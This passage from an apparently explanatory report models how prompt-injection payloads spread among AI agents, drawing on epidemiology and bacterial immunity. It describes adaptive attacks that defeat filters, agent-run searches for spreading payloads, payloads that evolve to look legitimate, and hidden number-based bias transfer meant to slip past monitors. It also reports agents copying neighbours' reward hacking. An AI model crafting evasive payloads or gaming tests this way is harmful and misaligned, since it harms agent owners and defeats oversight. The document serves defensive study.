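Consent is a problem even if the cure works perfectly. Wu and colleagues designed Cowpox for systems in which the defender cannot directly modify most agents, so it has to change the memory of agents that belong to others. An owner might refuse because the agent is part of an experiment, must keep an unaltered record, or already has a different defense that the cure would disrupt. Many countries also make it a crime to alter someone else's computer without permission, whatever the motive.

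Conventional computing has a precedent for a cure that spreads itself. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. Within days, somebody released another worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author had programmed it to delete itself the following year. But Welchia produced so much traffic while searching for new computers that it disrupted networks, including those of organisations that Blaster had not seriously affected.

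A company rarely needs to take these risks with its own agents, because it can test an update on a few of them, install it directly on the rest, and withdraw it if it causes trouble. A self-spreading cure is more useful on open networks with thousands of owners, where consent is hardest to get. A defender who released one there could limit the damage by giving it an expiry date and a maximum number of hops, and by letting it remove a payload but not add instructions.

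### Defense genes that travel

Bacteria have long had defenses that spread from cell to cell. Many of the genes for restriction-modification, CRISPR and abortive infection sit on plasmids or other mobile DNA, or in prophages (phage DNA lying dormant in a bacterium's chromosome). A bacterium can therefore acquire a complete defense from a neighbour in one step. It doesn't choose the new genes, and they may also harm it. In cholera bacteria, some mobile elements carry both defenses against phages and genes for antibiotic resistance, so a drug that selects for the resistance also spreads the defense.

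Mobile DNA benefits from keeping its host alive only while the host carries it. A prophage in *Salmonella* encodes BstA, a protein that stops phages from multiplying in infected cells. The prophage also has a short stretch of DNA that switches this defense off for its own copies, so BstA blocks rival phages but lets this one multiply. A company that released a cure for agents could include a similar exemption for its own messages, which other owners might find hard to detect.

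Losing some defenses can also kill a cell. In 1995, Ichizo Kobayashi and colleagues showed that bacteria often die after losing a plasmid that carries a restriction-modification system. The cell can no longer make the system's cutting enzyme or its marking enzyme. As the cell grows and divides, the marking enzyme becomes too scarce to tag all the new DNA, and the remaining cutting enzyme cuts the cell's own chromosome. A cure that made agents treat any attempt to remove it as an attack would be similarly hard to remove, even for the people who had released it.

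## How does immunity change the threshold for an epidemic?

Few of the defenses described so far stop every transmission, and an operator can rarely install one on every agent. An outbreak can still die out if this partial protection brings the reproduction number, R, below 1. With some assumptions about how agents meet, one can calculate how much imperfect protection is enough.

### From contacts to coverage

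Suppose an infected assistant exposes one other assistant a week for three weeks before the staff reset it, and 70% of exposures lead to infection. It then infects an average of 1 × 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 others. In general,

R0 = n × d × p

where n is the number of agents exposed per week, d is the number of weeks an agent stays infectious, and p is the probability that an exposure leads to infection. Halving any of the three halves R0, so resetting agents twice as fast helps as much as a filter that stops half of all infections.

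One infected agent leads to an average of R infections in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, counting the first agent, is 1/(1 − R).

Suppose a share c of the agents has a perfect defense and agents meet at random. The same share of exposures then reaches immune agents and causes no infections, so R = R0(1 − c). R is below 1 if c is greater than 1 − 1/R0, the critical coverage. For an R0 of 2.1, the critical coverage is 52%.

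That was the highest early value in the large runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The lowest was 1.3, which gives a critical coverage of 23%. Both values are rough estimates, so the percentages calculated from them are illustrations rather than forecasts of what a real company would need.

An agent with an imperfect defense can still catch a payload and pass it on. Let s be its chance of infection per exposure and f the number of agents it infects once infected, each as a fraction of the value for an undefended agent. Screening new memories mainly lowers s, and restricting outgoing files mainly lowers f.

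Suppose 70% of agents have a defense that halves both, and R0 is 2.1. An infected agent without the defense infects 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 undefended agents and 2.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.735 defended ones. The defended agents spread the payload half as well, so they count as about 0.37 undefended agents. The total is 1.00, which means the infected agent has exactly replaced itself. The general formulas are

R = R0[(1 − c) + c × s × f]

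critical coverage = (1 − 1/R0)/(1 − s × f)

The efficacy of the defense is 1 − s × f. To end an outbreak, coverage multiplied by efficacy must exceed 1 − 1/R0.

| Defense | s | f | Coverage needed if R0 is 2.1 | Coverage needed if R0 is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents all infection | 0 | – | 52% | 23% |
| Allows infection but stops all onward spread | 1 | 0 | 52% | 23% |
| Cuts infection by 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 58% | 26% |
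| Halves infection and onward spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 31% |
| Halves infection only | 0.5 | 1 | Full coverage is not enough | 46% |

At the higher R0, halving infection alone doesn't prevent an epidemic, because R is still 1.05 when every agent has the defense. But it would still prevent a lot of harm. If agents become vulnerable again after a reset, an outbreak levels off when so few clean agents are left that each infected agent infects only one more. With random mixing, the share of agents infected at any time is then 1 − 1/R, which is 52% without the defense and about 5% with it.

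The second row of the table corresponds to abortive infection. The restriction on shell commands in AgentWorm's trials had the opposite effect. It prevented the damage but reduced onward spread only from 76% to 70%. If s × f equals the ratio of those two rates, about 0.92, installing the restriction on every agent would lower R only from 2.1 to 1.9.

The third row resembles the effect of the written warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. The warning cut the infection rate per meeting from about half to 5% at most, so s was about 0.1. In this row, a warned agent that becomes infected is assumed to be as infectious as any other. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since no payload got past its first hop among warned agents.

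### Highly connected agents

These formulas assume that every agent has about the same number of contacts. But a coordinating agent, or one that maintains a company's templates, may reach hundreds of others. If contacts run both ways, such a hub is more likely to catch a payload and can then pass it to more agents.

Suppose 100 agents have four sharing partners each, and an infected agent has a 10% chance of infecting each partner before its next reset. A newly infected agent has three partners besides the one that infected it, so R is 0.3. Suppose instead that 90 of the agents have two partners and ten have 22. The average is still four, but 55% of links lead to one of the ten hubs. A newly infected agent therefore has an average of 12 partners besides the one that infected it, and R is 1.2.

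If the company gives a perfect defense to ten agents chosen at random, R falls only to about 1.1. If it protects the ten hubs instead, R falls to about 0.05, because the other agents have few partners and more than half of those are now immune. Files complicate this because they carry a payload only from writer to reader. An agent that writes a newsletter for the whole company but reads little could infect many others but is unlikely to be infected itself.

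*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) simulated infections on scale-free networks, an extreme case in which most nodes have few connections but some have a great many, and the largest hubs get larger as the network grows. The simulated networks had up to 8.5 million nodes, with an average of six connections per node. Infected nodes could infect their neighbours and became vulnerable again once cured.

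They found no threshold. In a large enough network, an infection persisted however slowly it spread, because the spread depends on the average of the squared number of connections, which has no upper limit in such networks.

The infected share could still be tiny. For slow infections, the researchers derived an approximate value of

2e^(−1/(mλ))

where λ is the rate of infection along each link divided by the cure rate, and m is half the average number of connections, or 3 here. If λ is 0.1, about 7% of nodes are infected at any time. If a defense halves λ, this falls to about 0.25%, but the infection doesn't disappear. In a network where every node had exactly six connections, the threshold would be about 0.17, so the infection would die out at either rate.

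Random immunisation of a scale-free network fails to prevent major outbreaks even at unrealistically high coverage, according to *Immunization of complex networks*, also by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani. The paper reports that protecting the most connected nodes first makes the network far less vulnerable. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) adds that random immunisation does reduce the number of infected nodes, but too slowly to raise the threshold much.

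Real populations only approach this ideal case, and the same review notes that large but finite networks do have a threshold, though a very low one. The results also don't apply to every uneven network. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* finds that infections behave as they do in an even network if hubs are rare enough, meaning that nodes become more than 16 times rarer each time the number of connections doubles.

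No one knows how uneven agents' contacts are. An ordinary office file may have a few readers, while a popular skill package can have many thousands of users.

In the large runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents had only three to nine sharing partners each, yet the top 20% of spreaders caused 69% of transmissions. This is partly because agents infected late had little time to infect others. But among agents infected by step 30, well before the runs ended, the top 20% still caused 62%. No GPT-5.6 Luna agent infected more than three others, while the three largest spreaders, which ran on other models, infected 19, 16 and 12.

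Each of those three was the most widely read agent in its run. Well-connected agents generally caught the payload earlier, but they were not more susceptible. Among agents that had at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few ended up infected.

If an operator had made the top 20% of agents immune in advance, and no other agent had infected their readers instead, an R of 2.1 would have fallen to about 0.65. Protecting a random 20% would have left it at about 1.7. The 0.65 figure is a best case, because the ranking was known only afterwards. An operator could rank agents by their number of readers instead, but this is an uncertain guide, because across the study's smaller workflows, the number of readers per file and other measures of network structure had almost no correlation with the share of agents infected.

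Operators can find hubs without a map of the network. In acquaintance immunisation, described in *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), they pick nodes at random and protect a random neighbour of each. In the example with 100 agents, a neighbour chosen this way is a hub 55% of the time, compared with 10% for an agent picked directly. Where assistants share files, an operator could pick assistants at random and protect the author of a file each one recently read.

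### Clustered gaps and long-lived files

Random mixing also implies that undefended agents are scattered evenly among the defended ones. In a company they are more likely to sit together, because a department tends to use one harness with one set of settings. Suppose that a share a of every agent's contacts is with agents of its own kind (defended or undefended) and the rest are random. For a perfect defense, the critical coverage becomes

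(1 − 1/R0)/(1 − a)

With an R0 of 2.1, the coverage needed to prevent an epidemic rises from 52% when agents mix at random to 70% when they reserve a quarter of their contacts for agents with the same defense status. If they reserve half, no coverage short of 100% is enough, because each undefended agent infects an average of at least 1.05 other undefended agents. A company could therefore report 80% coverage and still have an outbreak in the one department without the defense.

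Agents in the large simulated workflows clustered in this way. Two partners of the same agent were about twice as likely to share files with each other as they would be in a random network. All the agents in a run were equally undefended, so the study doesn't show how much clustered gaps in immunity would matter in practice.

The longer infected files circulate, the higher R0 is and the more immune coverage is needed to prevent an epidemic. Suppose an infected assistant leaves behind three infected files, each of which gets one new reader every ten time steps, and 70% of readers become infected. If the files circulate for ten steps, R0 is 3 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.1. If they circulate for 20 steps, R0 is 4.2, and the critical coverage for a perfect defense rises from 52% to 76%. If the operator withdraws every file after four steps, R0 is 0.84 and the outbreak dies out without any immune agents.

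Resetting the assistant after it has written the files changes none of these figures. Withdrawing the right files early is difficult because it may not be clear which ones will lead to the most infections. In 10 of the 12 large runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, more than half of all infected agents traced back to one of the three original infected files. In one run, the lead changed three times, and the file whose infections grew fastest at first accounted for only six agents.

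If an immune agent reports or quarantines an infected file instead of just ignoring the payload, it can also protect the next agent that reads the file.

### Herd immunity in bacteria

Herd immunity is the protection that immune individuals give others by interrupting transmission. In *CRISPR-based herd immunity can limit phage epidemics in bacterial populations*, Payne, Geyrhofer and colleagues (2018) tested it by mixing two strains of *Escherichia coli* and exposing them to the phage T7. Both strains had the same CRISPR system with a spacer, but only one strain's spacer matched the phage.

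The researchers had to keep the share of resistant cells constant during the experiment. They left out the genes for acquiring new spacers, so susceptible cells could not become immune. They also chose a target on the phage's DNA that CRISPR would cut only after the phage had halted the cell's growth. A resistant cell therefore destroyed phages but stopped multiplying once infected, so the resistant strain could not take over. The phage still killed about one resistant cell in 1,000.

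For each mixture, they added about 50 phages, roughly the number one infected cell releases, to each of 16 liquid cultures. After 18 hours, they checked which cultures had survived.

| Resistant cells | Cultures that survived |
|---|---|
| More than 99.6% | 16 of 16 |
| 99.2% | 10 of 16 |
| 98.4% | 4 of 16 |
| Less than 96.9% | 0 of 16 |

The threshold is so high because an infected cell releases about 86 phages on average. If each phage finds a cell, R0 is about 86, and the formula for a perfect defense gives a critical coverage of 98.8%. The mixed results near the threshold are probably due to chance, since the outcome depended on whether the first few phages entered susceptible or resistant cells.

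Bacterial growth changes the threshold slightly because the phages have to keep up with a growing population. If β is the number of phages released per cell, λ the time from infection to release, and α the bacteria's growth rate, the threshold is

H = (β − 1 − λα)/β

In the full-strength growth medium, β was 85.6, λ was 0.60 hours and α was 0.63 per hour, so H is 98.4%. The correction would be negligible for most animal diseases, because the host population hardly grows between one infection and the next.

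The growth rate had a much larger effect through its influence on the phages. When Payne and colleagues diluted the medium to half strength, the bacteria grew more slowly and each infected cell released only about 36 phages. Some cultures could now survive with fewer than 96.9% of their cells resistant, and the share had to be 75% or lower for all 16 to collapse. At one-fifth strength, every culture survived with 96.9% resistant cells, and the share had to fall to 50% for all of them to collapse. Bacteria usually grow more slowly in nature than in the laboratory, so the researchers expect herd immunity to be fairly common in places with few nutrients, such as soil.

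Partial immunity also slowed the phages before it could stop them. On agar plates, where phages spread outward from a single point, having just 10% resistant cells made the infected patches significantly smaller. The researchers' model gives the speed of spread, relative to a fully susceptible population, as

√(1 − r/H)

where r is the resistant share. At half the critical coverage, the infection advances at 71% of its full speed, and at nine-tenths of it, at 32%. The formula applies only when an infection spreads to near neighbours. It would fit agents that share files within small teams better than agents that can email anyone.

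Payne and colleagues argue that a defense against long-lived phages creates herd immunity only if it removes the phages. A cell that only prevents attachment leaves the phage free to find another cell, whereas CRISPR and restriction-modification destroy it. But *Phage-Resistant Phase-Variant Sub-populations Mediate Herd Immunity Against Bacteriophage Invasion of Bacterial Meta-Populations* reports herd immunity that relies on blocking attachment. In that case, the gene for the phage's attachment site mutates so often that the wider population always includes some resistant cells.

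### Computer viruses and the threshold

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) explains the models. Each day, an infected computer has some chance of infecting another (the virus's birth rate) and some chance of being discovered and cleaned (its death rate). A cleaned computer can catch the virus again. The birth rate divided by the death rate corresponds to R0, so the threshold is where the two rates are equal.

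In a simulation with 100 computers and a birth rate five times the death rate, the virus spread widely and then levelled off. When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the virus reached a few computers and died out.

In the models, a virus above the threshold also did not always spread exponentially. If people exchange disks with the same few colleagues, an infected computer's contacts soon have the virus too, and only computers at the edge of the outbreak infect new ones. Growth can then be roughly linear, as it was in the large runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

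IBM compared the models with six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. Of the thousands of viruses that existed, fewer than 10% had ever caused an incident among these PCs, and ten caused over two-thirds of the incidents in the most recent year. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) favours central reporting and response in companies, which raises a virus's death rate because staff find and clean infected computers sooner.

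Changes in how people used computers had a larger effect on computer viruses worldwide than antivirus software did, according to White and colleagues. For example, the Brain virus spread when people started a computer from an infected floppy disk and then used other disks in it. Once most PCs started from a hard disk, Brain had few chances to spread and became rare. Similarly, a change in how agents share files could lower R0 for many payloads at once, including ones that no filter recognises.

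A one-off clean-up does not have the lasting effect that immunity does. In early 1992, news reports about a virus called Michelangelo led huge numbers of people to check their computers, and they found many other viruses too. Incidents fell for a few months and then rose again, because the clean-up reduced the number of infected computers but did not change the conditions under which viruses spread.

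Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani explained the rarity of computer viruses differently. They analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found that those surviving the first two months typically lasted another 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. The surviving viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In an ordinary threshold model, viruses can persist at such low levels only if their infection rates are just above the threshold, and it seemed unlikely that this was true of them all. A network with large hubs would produce the same pattern at a wide range of infection rates.

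If most payloads are near an ordinary epidemic threshold, modestly improving every agent's defenses could eliminate them. If hubs sustain them, the same improvement would make them rarer without ending their spread, and protecting the hubs would be more urgent. The experiments on agents are too small to show which explanation applies, and the answer may differ between office files and public skill registries.

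### Harm on either side of the threshold

A payload below the threshold can still infect many agents. Each introduction leads to an average of five infections, including the first, if R is 0.8, and 20 if R is 0.95. An attacker who introduces the payload 100 times at an R of 0.8 would infect about 500 agents. At that R, each introduction would still infect an average of about 0.5 agents at the third hop.

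Even above the threshold, a payload may die out by chance, especially if transmission is very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* fitted a standard distribution to the number of agents that each infected agent infected. For Kimi-K2.6, it estimated an R of 2.1, with a few agents causing most of the spread. Under those estimates, a single infected agent would fail to start a lasting outbreak about 68% of the time, compared with 18% if all agents were equally infectious. A company could therefore see several payloads disappear and wrongly conclude that its R was below 1.

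R also does not measure how quickly an infection spreads. At an R of 2.1, one infection leads to about 1,700 new ones in the tenth generation if clean agents remain plentiful. That could take ten weeks if each generation lasts a week, or ten hours if each lasts an hour. Staff who take a day to respond might contain the slower outbreak but would be too late for the faster one.

Nor does R measure damage, since even the first infection can be disastrous if that agent can delete a company's backups.

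Finally, each payload has its own R, which can change when the payload does. In the example where 70% of agents have a defense that halves both infection and onward spread, R is almost exactly 1. If a new wording gets past the protection against infection but the defense still halves onward spread, s returns to 1 and R rises to about 1.4, even though the same 70% of agents still run the defense.

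## How do attackers and payloads adapt to defenses?

An attacker can privately search for a payload that passes a defense before releasing anything. Agents can also produce one by accident when they alter a payload while copying it, and any version that passes the defense then spreads further than the rest. Each transmission that a defender prevents removes a chance for accidental change, but containing outbreaks does not slow a private search.

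### How phages overcome bacterial defenses

Phages change only by accident, yet they have evolved ways past most of the well-studied defenses. The simplest way is to lose the sequence that the defense targets. Phage K, which infects staphylococci, has about 127,000 letters of DNA but no copy of GATC, a site that a common staphylococcal restriction enzyme cuts. A random sequence of the same length and composition would contain several hundred copies. A phage may need to change only one letter in the stretch that the spacer matches to escape CRISPR.

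Other phages disable the defense. The phage T7 makes a protein called Ocr, which resembles DNA in shape and electric charge, so some restriction enzymes bind to it instead of to the phage's DNA. In 2013, Joseph Bondy-Denomy and colleagues discovered anti-CRISPR proteins, which block the Cas proteins that find and cut matching DNA. Anti-CRISPR proteins work whichever spacers the cell has stored, whereas a mutation in the target helps a phage only against cells with a particular spacer. Bacteria therefore cannot recover from an anti-CRISPR protein by storing another piece of the phage.

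A phage has to make its anti-CRISPR protein inside the cell it infects, and the cell often destroys the phage's DNA before there is enough of the protein. Two teams, led by Mariann Landsberger and Adair Borges, showed in 2018 that phages with anti-CRISPR genes multiplied only if there were enough of them at the start, and otherwise died out. A failed infection leaves some of the protein behind, which weakens the cell's immunity for a while, so the next phage to enter is more likely to succeed.

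If a phage succeeds only in a cell that another phage has already entered, successful infections can rise much faster than the number of phages. Suppose phages enter cells at random. With one phage per 100 cells, about one cell in 20,000 receives two or more. With 100 times as many phages, about one cell in four does, so the number of successful infections rises roughly 5,000-fold.

An agent might weaken in a similar way if it refused a payload but saved the document containing it to memory. A later message could then refer to that document as established background. No experiment on agents has tested this directly, although repeated attempts did raise AgentWorm's success rate against some models. If failed attempts do weaken agents this way, a test that exposes each agent only once will underestimate the danger from an attacker who sends hundreds of messages. Clearing the context and any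 new memories after a refusal would remove what the failed attempt left there.

### Mixtures of immune types

Bacteria in one population often carry different spacers against the same phage. In 2016, Stineke van Houte and colleagues tested whether this variety protects them. They isolated 48 clones of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, each immune to the same phage through a different spacer, and exposed the clones to the phage singly or in mixtures of up to 48. Phages often evolved to infect a clone on its own, but in diverse mixtures they could not overcome the bacteria's immunity by mutation and quickly died out.

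Every cell in both kinds of population was immune at the start, so the difference came from how many cells a mutant phage could infect. A mutant that escapes one spacer can infect every cell in a population of identical clones. In an even mixture of 48 clones, it can infect only one cell in 48, and the others destroy it. It would need 48 separate mutations to infect them all. Hélène Chabas and colleagues (2018) modeled this effect mathematically and confirmed in phage experiments that the chance of an epidemic falls rapidly as the diversity of resistance rises.

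Suppose an agent population has *k* equally common types, each with a different defense, and contacts are random. A variant that passes only one of the defenses would have a reproduction number of R0/k. With an R0 of 2.1, as in the earlier examples, that would be 1.05 with two types and 0.7 with three, so three types would be enough to stop it. Bacteria need far more types against a phage that releases dozens of copies from each cell.

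Agents that share one model and one filter are like the identical clones, since a variant that infects one can probably infect the rest. But mixing models may help less than mixing spacers, because the same text can work on several models. The action payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash as well. If a variant passes two of three defenses, R is 1.4 and the outbreak continues. An attacker can also put passages aimed at different models into one file, whereas a phage has to acquire each mutation by chance.

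The types also need to be mixed among agents that share files. If three departments each use a different model, a payload tuned to one department's model is still suited to every agent in that department. None of the large spread experiments tested a mixed population.

### Attackers who know the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tests twelve defenses against attackers who can adapt to them. The defenses were meant to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers attacked them with optimisation using the model's internal gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search with a language model, and a contest among human attackers.

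| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark or surround outside text | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for spotlighting and sandwiching |
| Training the model to resist | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
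| Hidden checks on the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON once the attackers knew its design |

The human attackers eventually beat every defense they faced. Narisetty and colleagues describe similar results from Jia and others, who raised the attack success rate to about 100% against StruQ on one benchmark and to 88% against a related defense, SecAlign. The same researchers found that Attention Tracker, a detector that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks, missed 69% of existing attacks on a different benchmark and all of them after a trivial change to the text.

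These experiments measured whether a single injection succeeds. A self-propagating payload must also persist and be copied, and wording chosen to defeat a filter may not survive copying well. The success rates therefore show that such filters are unreliable, but not that an epidemic would follow each time one fails.

Controls outside the model have held up better so far. Progent reports success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for attacks on the language model that writes its permissions, and Narisetty and colleagues found the same low range with a weaker agent. To beat a fixed rule, an attacker has to achieve the goal using only actions the rule allows, and nobody tried such an attack in these tests. This restriction may not be much of an obstacle for an attacker who only wants a payload to spread, because the payload only needs the agent to write a summary or reply to a message, which is usually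 permitted.

### What a search costs

*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives the most detailed account of what it takes to find a payload that spreads. An AI agent, Muse Spark 1.3, rewrote the attack, ran it on simulated workflows, examined its failures and logged what it learned. People redirected the agent when it got stuck. The search for each model stopped when a version reached a second hop in more than half of its runs and worked on workflows the agent had not used in the search.

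| Model under attack | Jobs | Cost of calls to that model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | $1.71 | Succeeded |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | $33.18 | Succeeded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | $89.44 | Succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $198.58 | Succeeded |
| Grok 4.6 | 571 | $58.97 | Stopped because of cost |

These figures exclude the cost of the search agent and of the people supervising it, and the searches faced no added filter or warning.

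Finding a working attack took about 37 times as many jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna as for GPT-OSS-120B, so Luna's resistance made the search harder. But an attacker pays for the search only once and can then use the result against every agent running that model. A cost of $199 would deter almost no attacker who expected to reach thousands of agents. The added delay may help defenders more than the added cost, particularly if they change the model or its defenses before the search ends.

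Failure early in a search is weak evidence of how it will end. After about 570 jobs, roughly 10% of recent runs against GPT-5.6 Luna were reaching a second hop. The rate then stayed near zero for another 1,500 jobs before rising gradually, without a single breakthrough. For Grok 4.6, the rate was about 20% when the search against it stopped. *Share-Borne AI Virus* predicts that a longer search would probably have succeeded but does not test this, so the result does not show whether Grok 4.6 is immune or vulnerable.

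By this standard, the 150 or so payloads that failed against the written warning in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments were a short search. The search method also matters. Their usual breeding procedure never found a file-deleting payload that spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, but Claude Code, a coding agent, found one by reading the transcripts and revising a single version at a time. A more capable search agent might also do better against the warning.

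More searching does not always improve an attack. For the version of the file-sharing attack that uses no outside service, every change the search proposed made the attack worse, so the developers kept the original. The search succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro but took longer than expected, because accidental differences between the companies hosting the model made the same attack behave inconsistently.

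### Spreading without asking to be spread

Many of the defenses described so far, including the written warning and the Virtual Donkey, rely on signs of copying. An attacker could avoid both with a payload that contains no request to pass it on and causes no lengthy repetition. Searches have mostly not tried such payloads, since breeding methods like that of Papadopoulos and colleagues tend to produce explicit requests to be passed on.

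In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) passed on a preference without naming it in any message, by using hidden associations inside a language model. A model told to love a certain three-digit number may become more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite, although the two seem unrelated. They tried all 1,000 such numbers on the model Qwen2.5-7B and kept those with the strongest effects.

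They then connected six agents in a chain. The first was instructed to love one of these numbers and to share that feeling, while the other five had ordinary instructions. Each agent read a message from the one before and wrote to the next. Afterwards the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations that had mentioned the animal in question, which were under 1% of the total.

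Talking about any number changed the answers somewhat, so the fairest comparison is with numbers chosen at random. The numbers selected for the lion made the first agent name it, on average, 20 times as often as random numbers did. The ratio was 6.3 for the second agent and 2.1 for the sixth. By the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

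A test with more serious content produced much smaller effects. Weckbecker and colleagues chose two sets of numbers, one that made the model more likely to repeat common misconceptions and one that made it less likely, and ran them through a chain of three agents. Accuracy differed between the two sets by 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third. By comparison, an openly misaligned system prompt lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

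A bias that weakens at every hop cannot sustain an epidemic. The links between numbers and animals also differ from model to model, and the researchers started the chain by explicitly telling the first agent to share its liking for the number. Weckbecker and colleagues argue that the method would get past paraphrasing and monitoring, but they tested neither defense. The effect might well survive a paraphrase that kept the number, but a harness that removed irrelevant numbers would probably stop it.

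Even so, the experiment shows a gap in defenses aimed at copying. A filter that examined the messages would find agents chatting about a number, but no instruction about lions and no long passage repeated from one message to the next. A memory check for instructions from outsiders would find nothing to flag either.

Agents can also spread a behaviour by imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent worked on the same programming problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours. The researchers planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. The set-up did not require the cheats to ask others to copy them. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the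 rule, so this kind of spread depends heavily on the task.

Programmers routinely copy code from colleagues, so copying is a poor sign of infection. Because there may be no suspicious text to find, a defender would have to check the behaviour itself, for instance by testing whether the code solves the problem.

### Payloads that change as they spread

Ordinary paraphrasing can also hide a payload's purpose. In *Corrupting Ties*, a 2026 study of biased messages in networks of agents, one agent seemed to resist a bias it received directly but not the same bias after another agent reworded it. The paper suggests that the reworded version was harder to detect, but that the effect may depend on how clearly the bias was expressed.

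Such changes can accumulate into an adaptation only if the altered versions are passed on and some spread better than others. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this in chains of 20 hops, using their four action payloads and 20 meetings per hop. Between hops they erased everything except SOUL.md, so the payload could survive only in that file. They measured change by the share of six-word sequences in each copy that also appeared in the original.

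All four payloads reached the twentieth hop. The payload that labelled code files and the one that deleted users' files changed little, because altered versions soon died out. The payload that ran an installation script lost part of its text early and then changed little. The cryptocurrency advertisement split into two groups, one that drifted slowly from the original and one that no longer resembled it.

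The researchers then tested each surviving version from the twentieth hop in 50 new meetings. Some versions of the advertisement and the installation payload infected more agents than the originals. In general, the successful changes made the payload seem more legitimate or less forceful. Some versions credited a named agent or carried a growing list of earlier carriers. Others softened an order into a suggestion or explained why an agent might choose to take part. One version of the advertisement stated that readers were free to alter or drop it.

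This is evidence of selection, but on a small scale. With 50 meetings per version, an infection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the best of several versions will tend to look better than it is. Erasing the other files also made the setting artificial. The payloads adapted to spreading among agents that had no defense. Nobody has yet shown a payload evolving to get past a filter or a warning through copying alone.

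Selection favours whatever gets copied, including versions of a payload that have lost the harmful part, so an attacker who wants a certain action carried out may prefer exact copying.

### How quickly a payload escapes

Suppose each transmission has a probability *u* of producing a variant that passes the defense. The chance that a single transmission does not produce one is 1 − u, so the chance that none of *n* independent transmissions does is (1 − u)^n. The chance of at least one escape is

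1 − (1 − u)^n

If *u* is one in 1,000, the chance of escape is about 10% after 100 transmissions, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. Halving the number of transmissions per week doubles the time to reach each of these levels, so blocking some transmissions delays escape even when it does not end the outbreak.

A new variant can still die out by chance before it spreads. At the 68% risk of early extinction estimated for Kimi-K2.6, the chance of a lasting escape after 1,000 transmissions would fall from 63% to 27%.

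The formula also assumes that *u* is the same every time, which is often wrong. Narisetty and colleagues quote results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker, which succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some cases evidently resisted repeated attempts far better than others. The value of *u* for self-propagating payloads is unknown, so the formula is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a date.

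It also leaves out what happens after a variant appears. A defense that covers only some agents lets the original payload keep spreading and producing variants, and it favors any variant that can also infect defended agents. Suppose a company has 100,000 agents and R0 is 2. The defense stops the original payload completely wherever it is installed. A variant can pass the defense but is 20% less infectious, perhaps because its wording is subtler, so its R is 1.6 at any coverage. An attacker infects 100 undefended agents, no agent catches the payload twice, and *u* is again one in 1,000.

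| Coverage | R of the original | Transmissions of the original | Chance that a variant appears | R of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | About 80,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 | About 19,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 400 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 67 | 6% | 1.6 |

Without the defense, variants appear but spread more slowly than the original, which infects most of the agents first. At 40% coverage, variants are still almost certain to appear, and they now spread faster than the original. At 80%, a variant would have an even greater advantage but would probably never arise. A variant spreads faster than the original if its loss of infectiousness is smaller than the product of the defense's coverage and efficacy.

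Chabas and colleagues found the same pattern in their model and in their experiments with phages. Escape mutants were most likely to emerge and spread when an intermediate share of the bacteria was resistant. A company that has begun installing a new defense therefore has reason to finish quickly, because months at 40% coverage would give a circulating payload thousands of chances to escape. Speed helps less against an attacker who has already found an escape variant in private. That variant has an R of 1.6 at every level of coverage, so the outbreak will grow until the company changes the defense or reduces contact between its agents.

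## What does immunity cost, and why do populations go without it?

A defense protects a population only while its members keep it, but individuals often do better without it. Biologists can study this closely in bacteria, because losing a defense usually leaves evidence in the cell's genome.

### When a defense attacks its own cell

CRISPR sometimes stores a piece of the cell's own chromosome as a spacer. *CRISPR-Cas Systems and the Paradox of Self-Targeting Spacers* (Wimmer and Beisel, 2020) calls this a paradox because the system should then attack the chromosome and kill the cell. Yet *CRISPR-Cas systems target endogenous genes to impact bacterial physiology* reports that about 20% of bacteria with CRISPR have such a spacer and that it seldom does them serious harm. Anti-CRISPR proteins may be restraining the system in these cells. The 20% figure also excludes cells killed by their own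 spacers, because they leave no descendants to sequence.

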